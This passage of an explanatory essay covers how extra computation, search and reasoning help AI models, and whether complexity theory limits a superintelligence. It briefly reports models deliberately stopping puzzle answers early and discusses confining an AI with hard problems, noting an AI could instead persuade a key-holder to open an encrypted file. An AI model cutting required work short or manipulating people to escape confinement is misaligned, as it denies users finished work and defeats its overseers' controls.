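When p is 0.9 and k is 3, each step succeeds 99.86 per cent of the time and takes about 3.7 votes. The 50-step task takes about 187 votes and succeeds 93 per cent of the time. For a million steps, a lead of eight votes gives a 98 per cent chance of success at about ten votes per step. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as the number of repeated comparisons does in noisy sorting.

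Using small models that don't reason before answering, MAKER completed a 20-disk puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. But voting works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so it can't correct an error the models make consistently. The researchers had also divided the task into steps in advance, and a known rule determines every move. The experiment therefore shows that a system can reliably carry out a very long procedure, but not that it can find one.

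### Repeating whole attempts

The simplest way to spend more computation is to attempt the whole task many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. Averaged over many tasks, this chance can shrink much more slowly, because some tasks are far harder than others. The table shows four tasks whose chances of success per attempt range from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

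| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Every tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 percentage points, or roughly one more solved task. The easy tasks were already solved and the rest needed ten times as many attempts, so the averages alone could wrongly suggest that attempts were becoming less useful.

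Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found slow rises of this kind across several models and tests. On a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. If every fault had had a 15.9 per cent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 27 attempts would have fixed 99 per cent of them, so the chances must have varied widely between faults. None of eight small models in the Pythia family solved any programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

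Weak models can still be good value. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent of the faults and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent and cost $39.

These gains depend on a way to recognise a correct answer, such as running a program's tests. On mathematics questions without such a check, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9 per cent of questions in 100 attempts and to 98.4 per cent in 10,000. But when a vote or a scoring model picked one answer, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. A vote favours common answers, so it tends to miss the rare right ones that extra attempts find.

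### Trading training for search

Training can raise p, which extra attempts leave unchanged. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far one can replace the other in the game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to look ahead from them.

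On a 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training allowed the program to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. A program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth in playing strength with computation for Connect Four and Pentago.

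The training needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. The number of positions grew much faster. Going from 8-by-8 to 9-by-9 adds 17 cells, which can be empty, black or white in about 129 million ways. Learned guidance let the program ignore almost all of this increase, much as good move ordering does in alpha–beta pruning. But the training needed still grew exponentially, and if it continued at the same rate, a 19-by-19 board would take about 280 million times as much as a 9-by-9 one.

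### Logic puzzles with more houses

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, use extra computation within a single attempt. This gives them a chance to detect a contradiction and go back without starting again.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 puzzles about people in a row of houses. Clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" determine who lives where, what they drink and so on. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, or 216 for three of each and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each. The general problem is NP-complete. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Unlike GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 produce a long chain of reasoning.

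| Possible arrangements | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, vote among 128 | GPT-4o, any of 128 correct | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 80.0 | 84.7 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 19.6 | 32.1 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 2.5 | 7.5 | 49.0 | 59.5 | 78.0 |
| 10¹⁰ or more | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 42.5 |

On the two hardest groups, o1-preview solved more puzzles in one chain of reasoning than GPT-4o did in 128 attempts, even when a single correct attempt counted as success. o1-preview used about 5,300 tokens, while GPT-4o used about 540 per attempt, or 70,000 for all 128. We would expect this from the arithmetic of compounding errors if longer reasoning lets a model correct mistakes along the way. However, the two models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

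Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of times a standard solver hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview used about 400 reasoning tokens per contradiction. Above about 30 contradictions, its reasoning stopped getting longer. The model may therefore do worse on large puzzles partly because it doesn't use more steps when they are needed.

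### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a more extreme version of this pattern in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four kinds of puzzle and increased the puzzles' size gradually. Models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning helped on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left.

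In the Tower of Hanoi, the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Compounding errors don't fully explain this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it succeeded 95 per cent of the time and made errors at a constant rate, it would have solved about 66 per cent of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and its first wrong move in the rest would have come about halfway through on average. In the study, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, so the error rate per move must have been higher on larger puzzles. Giving the models the solution method in advance didn't help.

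In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Some models also deliberately cut their answers short, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but pointed out that the collapse came at 100 to 200 moves, well within the limit, and a shortage of space can't easily explain a wrong move at move 40.

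Lawsen was clearly right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, but the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs need only 11 crossings.

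The other dispute was about tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. A model that writes and runs a program is enough for someone who only needs the answer, as it was when models used code to list matching pairs in long texts.

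We can learn little about search from either side's Tower of Hanoi results. The number of moves grows exponentially, but a simple rule gives each one, so the solution is long but easy to find. River crossing requires search, but Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models did badly on it partly because examples with more pairs are rare on the web. The point at which these models collapsed was also not a lasting limit for AI systems, since MAKER completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi only five months later.

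### Choosing which experiments to run

A wrong step in a puzzle wastes a few tokens, but testing one idea in machine-learning research can take hours on an expensive processor, so it matters more which ideas a researcher tries. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well AI models and people make these choices. On eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, the person or model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. With at most 40 hours on one processor, the same AI coding agent carried out the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming skill couldn't decide the outcome.

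Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, its compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. On the same scale, o1, the best model in the ZebraLogic tests, had a multiplier of 0.07.

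The limit on processor time also let Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much extra reasoning helps, because reasoning could help only by leading to better experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 did better at higher reasoning settings. In one version, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. The required thinking raised its efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53 per cent more, but the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, meaning no improvement.

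Extra reasoning may also help models judge proposals before anyone runs an experiment. On TASTE, a separate test in which models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, Claude Fable 5 scored 48 per cent at low effort, about the same as guessing, and 60 per cent at maximum effort. The test has only 92 comparisons, so the gain is about 11 more correct answers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77 per cent of the time.

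A good prediction can replace an experiment, much as a good evaluation of a chess position can replace further search. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier results in the same run. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. If a search accepts lucky results as progress, its check on each step is unreliable, and later experiments may build on a change that did nothing.

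The tasks were also unusually easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this may reflect the tasks more than the models. TasteVal therefore shows that a model can search among known methods and their combinations more efficiently than experts, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can invent new ones.

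### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI ran a far larger search on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow allow speeds to grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents, which could run code and message each other, proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the proof took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. Writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

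OpenAI executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

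A blind search with that much computation would not get far. Even if the agents had tested a complete candidate proof with each of the 130 billion tokens, they could have covered every combination of only 36 yes-or-no choices. A proof of this kind involves far more choices, so the model's judgement must have ruled out nearly all possible arguments before any agent tried them.

People also guided the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. About 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had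 received ideas this way. OpenAI also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the search.

The search may have benefited from outside information too. OpenAI began it after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while OpenAI described its Euler solution as totally different. If the agents did get a hint about the method, they could have needed much less searching, so the dispute affects how much of the result we should credit to the search.

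OpenAI did not run a smaller search for comparison, so its result doesn't show how many agents the problem required. Discoveries can take very different amounts of computation. Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with about 1/9,000 of the output that went into the Navier–Stokes proof.

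## Does computational complexity limit a superintelligence?

AI systems have found proofs that no blind search could have reached, because good judgement let them ignore nearly all the possibilities. A superintelligence would still face the same exponential growth as everyone else, and some writers argue that complexity theory therefore limits what any AI could do. How much this growth would matter depends on which inputs come up in practice, how good an answer has to be and how much a small advantage is worth.

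### The argument and its arithmetic

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that problems such as packing a bag or planning a round trip will limit any AI, however clever it is. The investment firm Pebblebed published the piece on its website. His reasoning is that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, because the word has no technical definition, but complexity theorists can prove them about hard problems. Their results cover every possible algorithm, so they apply equally to a person and a superintelligence. Engineers could also use hard problems deliberately to confine an AI, as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers.

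Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* adds limits from physics, including Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature, the Sun's entire output for a year is enough for about 2¹⁸¹ erasures. A conventional computer that erased only one bit for each subset it tried could therefore use all that energy trying every subset of 181 items.

A less extreme gain in speed leads to the same conclusion. The table covers the person from earlier, who makes 14,400 comparisons in a working day, and a reasoner a million times as fast. In the last row, each line of play counts as one comparison.

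| Task | Person, one day | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for one item | 14,400 items | 14.4 billion items |
| Sort from best to worst | 1,380 items | about 500 million items |
| Compare every pair | 170 items | about 170,000 items |
| Try every subset | 13 items | 33 items |
| Follow every line of play in chess | 2 turns | 6 turns |

A million-fold increase is plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) reports that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a million-fold in total. But if the tasks that matter are like those in the last two rows, the faster reasoner gains only 20 items or four turns of chess. Even perfect alpha–beta pruning would only double the four turns to eight.

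Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the steps of this argument in order to attack them. To conclude from the table that a superintelligence would be weak, one has to assume that the inputs met in practice are hard ones, that only exact answers are good enough, and that nobody can replace the problem with an easier one. One also has to assume that a reasoner gains an advantage only by handling much larger problems, and that the problems are as hard as they seem.

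### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. If each of 100 links could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard, even in a simplified model with the chain on a grid and only two kinds of amino acid. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, gave protein folding as an example of the exponentially difficult problems that he said would limit a superintelligence.

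In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in a blind test with a median backbone error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. It had learned from the known structures of roughly 170,000 proteins. It also compared each protein with related proteins in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape.

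AlphaFold did not solve the NP-hard problem. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and nothing suggests that it could predict the structure of a sequence designed to encode a difficult logic puzzle. But cells rarely contain such sequences. Natural proteins usually fold within seconds, and evolution has removed most of the hard cases because a protein that folds too slowly is no use to the organism that makes it.

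In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a very simple neural network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output can correctly classify every example in a labelled set. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out, this is a worst-case result and does not mean that training is hard in practice. Engineers now train networks with billions of parameters. They use far larger networks than the task strictly needs, and they don't insist on a perfect fit.

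The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that NP-hardness doesn't rule out solving the particular input someone cares about. A commenter on the post objects that intelligence must eventually come down to trying possibilities, as evolution does. One reply is that people already design engines and processors by trying at most a tiny fraction of the possible designs. Someone who had never seen a processor might well guess that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error.

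Neither the post nor Gwern shows that every valuable problem has structure that makes it easier to solve. Proteins are a favourable case because nature had already solved each instance. We have no similar reason to expect such structure in a problem like finding the cheapest way to reorganise an economy.

### Nearly shortest tours

Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but a company loses little by driving slightly further. Gwern cites a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities around the world. By 2007 researchers had found a tour at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one, which would add less than five kilometres to a journey of 10,000 kilometres. They had also found the shortest tour for a problem with 85,900 cities.

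Existing software already plans routes well, so an AI could too, but a superintelligence would have little room to improve on it. If the software comes within 0.05 per cent of the best answer, no amount of intelligence can shorten the route by more than that. To outperform people in logistics, an AI would have to use other means, such as predicting demand better or choosing different places to deliver to.

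Approximation does not always help. Some problems are NP-hard even to approximate, and a nearly correct password or mathematical proof may be useless.

### Changing the task

A reasoner can sometimes avoid a hard problem. Gwern notes that robots may be worse than people at finding their way around a warehouse, but the owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that the robots always know where they are. Similarly, a courier company that has trouble planning rounds of 120 stops could persuade customers to collect their parcels from ten lockers. There are only 3.6 million possible orders for ten stops, and a computer can try them all in less than a second.

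The limits on weather forecasts are harder to get around. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially, and Raye points out that the precision needed also grows exponentially with the length of the forecast. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 40 days. A faster computer would not help, because the forecaster lacks precise enough data.

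Gwern answers problems of this kind with a remark, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict whatever is stable and control whatever is unstable. Someone who could steer storms, for example, would have less need to forecast them. Nobody can do this yet, and a superintelligence would have to solve a difficult engineering problem before it could.

### What a small advantage is worth

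A superintelligence that could handle only slightly larger problems than people can might still get very different results. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose highest rating was about 2882. Under the standard rating formula, Komodo would score about 94 per cent against Carlsen, and if no games were drawn, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, doubling a program's computation let it win two-thirds of its games, although the same doubling lets an exhaustive search of subsets handle only one more item.

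Small savings can matter in business too. A shipping company that spends 97 pounds for every 100 it earns makes a profit of 3 pounds. If it cuts its costs by 1 per cent, its profit rises by almost a third.

Gwern also gives neuron counts for various animals. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, or 113 times as many. If those neurons did nothing but try every subset of a set of items, a person could handle about seven more items than a cat. The comparison is loose, since neurons are not computational steps and people also have language and written records. But it shows that we can infer very little about what a mind can achieve from the number of items it could search exhaustively.

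But some advantages stop growing. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and extra intelligence adds nothing once both players make no mistakes. Whether small advantages add up therefore depends on the task and on how much room for improvement remains.

A superintelligence could also use its speed on tasks where the work grows linearly. Reading a million documents takes a million times as much work as reading one, but a million copies of an AI could share the reading. Each copy would face the same complexity limits as a single person, but the group could do a million people's work. Genewein and colleagues list a recent achievement in which a program of about 500,000 lines was translated into another programming language in under two weeks. This kind of work is much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Raye, who argues that no intelligence can escape its limits,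 also expects that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

### AI that designs better AI

Naam mainly argued against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself by designing more and more intelligent successors. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so that a mind of intelligence 2 takes four times as much work as a mind of intelligence 1, and suppose a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2 in a year. That mind works twice as fast as its designer, so in the next year it can build one of intelligence 2.83, since 2.83² is twice 2². The following generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series never passes 4.

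Gwern objects that this model gives every generation the same amount of computation. If the hardware also doubles each year, the mind of intelligence 2 can do four times as much work as its designer did. That is enough to build a mind of intelligence 4, which can build one of intelligence 8 once the hardware doubles again. Intelligence then doubles every year, even though the difficulty is still quadratic.

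More hardware helps much less if the difficulty is exponential. If each extra unit of intelligence doubles the work, doubling the hardware each generation adds only one unit per generation, apart from what the designers' greater intelligence contributes. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, or even whether a single number can measure intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think that steady progress might need exponentially more computation, but also that capabilities might grow in proportion to computation, and they don't think anyone can give a definitive answer.

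### Cryptography and the RSA-896 record

Unlike protein folding, the problems cryptographers need are hard for typical inputs, not only the worst ones, and a nearly correct answer to them is useless. This makes cryptography the best case for Adams's argument.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large secret prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from their product takes far longer. The best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

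exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps to factor a number N. This grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, but more slowly than an exponential.

The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's AI agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and the calculations ran on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

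The table uses the formula to estimate how much work each size takes. The figures are rough because the formula leaves out some smaller terms.

| Length of the number | Work compared with 829 bits | Factored in public? |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 | 2020 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 times | 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 6.7 times | 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | about 200 times | No |
| 2,048 bits | about 230 billion times | No |

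Better engineering and spare hardware therefore added 67 bits to the record, or about 8 per cent. That may matter, because some old systems still use 1,024-bit keys, and breaking one takes only about 30 times as much work as the new record. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now do it. But even with a million times as much computation as the 896-bit record took, the same method would reach only about 1,480 bits, well short of the 2,048 bits that are now common. Doubling the length of a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the work of breaking it by about a billion, but multiplies the work of using it by only about eight with textbook arithmetic.

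The complexity argument holds up so far, but it depends on nobody finding a better method of factoring. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would factor numbers in polynomial time on a large enough quantum computer. No theorem rules out a fast method for ordinary computers either. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, so such a method could exist even if P ≠ NP.

An attacker may also not need to break the cipher. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption, including tampering with computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting bugs in software. Adams's proposal to confine an AI with hard problems has the same weakness. Even if a strong cipher stopped an AI from reading an encrypted file, the AI could still persuade somebody who had the key to open it. Adams accepts that cryptography doesn't translate directly into a method for AI safety.

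One commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers, but doubts that this would protect anyone, since a sufficiently powerful AI could do harm without breaking them. The commenter assumes that the AI could develop the technology it would need, which is a separate question from whether it could break a cipher.

### What the refutations of 2026 imply

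Adams calls complexity theory "an incredibly strong mathematical edifice" and writes that all serious researchers believe P ≠ NP. Within months of the essay, AI systems did much of the work of disproving several of the field's other assumptions, including ETH, SETH and the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths.

These results don't refute Adams's argument, which rests on P ≠ NP. They also have almost no effect on what anyone can compute, because the new algorithms either save little work or are faster only on inputs too large for anyone to process.

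Intelligence can't change a problem's complexity, but a more intelligent reasoner might find a better algorithm than any now known. AI systems did this in 2026 for problems on which experts had made little progress in decades. So we can't take today's best algorithms as a guide to what a superintelligence could do, except where someone has proved a matching lower bound.

AI systems have also proved some lower bounds. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication applies to every arithmetic circuit, including any that a superintelligence might design, but not to other kinds of computation.

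The run of refutations may also make false hypotheses seem more common than they are. A single algorithm can refute a hardness hypothesis, whereas confirming one requires a proof about every possible algorithm. We would therefore expect the false hypotheses to be settled first, even if most were true. P ≠ NP could be true and remain unproved for a long time, and the fact that nobody has refuted it so far is only modest evidence in its favour.

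### The claim that nobody can train a human-like AI

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a separate argument from complexity, claiming to prove that building a human-level AI by machine learning is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. Dr Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Some program within the size limit is certain to be good enough. The method needs only a reasonable chance of producing a program that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If n is the length of a situation's description, "slightly" means by at least 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For a description of 100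 bits, 1/n² is a hundredth of a percentage point.

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers and promises that either some efficient program below a certain size answers every question correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara to show that this is intractable.

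Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it several times on the examples and test the resulting programs on new examples. If any of the programs clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, it almost certainly doesn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learning method can exist unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

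Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely to appear within the next few decades. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that seem human only because people don't test them rigorously enough. They also regard the theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some pattern, but not that human behaviour is such a pattern. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a fast procedure can generate, and a method that handled all of those patterns would be far more powerful than one that handled human behaviour.

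Guerzhoy points out that if the argument worked, it would also prove that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter than average grey. Nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour, so it would apply equally to these tasks. Similarly, the fact that satisfiability is NP-complete doesn't show that a particular logical formula is hard to satisfy.

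This objection also undermines the claim about a lower bound. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on arbitrary patterns. They did not show that the first change outweighs the second.

Learning always depends on such a restriction. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains this with the "no free lunch" results of learning theory. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and has to predict the next one. Of all the patterns that fit the answers so far, half continue with "yes" and half with "no", so averaged over all of them, every learner is right half the time. People can learn because the world follows only some of these patterns and their minds favour the right kind. The same results would apply to a child learning to talk, so they don't show a weakness specific to machines.

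Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains patterns no fast method can learn, since people can follow all sorts of procedures, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that such cases may not be interesting. No learner could predict what someone will write using a secret random code, but nobody would call a machine less than human for failing at that. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human-like AI is possible.

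Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only patterns that a fast procedure can generate, which would include human behaviour if the mind is a fast procedure. But countless patterns that have nothing to do with people also meet this condition. A later article by some of the same researchers, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the original conclusion without discussing Guerzhoy's objection in its main text.

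The performance of language models also counts against applying the theorem to human behaviour. These models predict the next word in texts thousands of words long far better than random guessing does, and the theorem is supposed to rule out that kind of success in complex situations. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but it is a weak criticism because 100-bit descriptions can distinguish about 10³⁰ situations, so a system that was right in 99.9 per cent of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁷.

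Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. The argument doesn't directly contradict the theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour, but it is a better reply to the claim that no feasible process could create a human-level mind.

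The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* suggests that designing a general intelligence is intractable and that evolution succeeded only by extraordinary luck. In a large enough universe this would happen somewhere, and only the beings it produced would be there to wonder about it. One commenter replied that the same reasoning would seem to rule out programs that play chess or recognise objects, which people had already built. The original poster answered that such programs are too narrow to count. The post also predicted that engineers would have to copy the difficult part of intelligence from the human brain. Engineers have since trained systems that write software, hold conversations and prove theorems without copying a brain.
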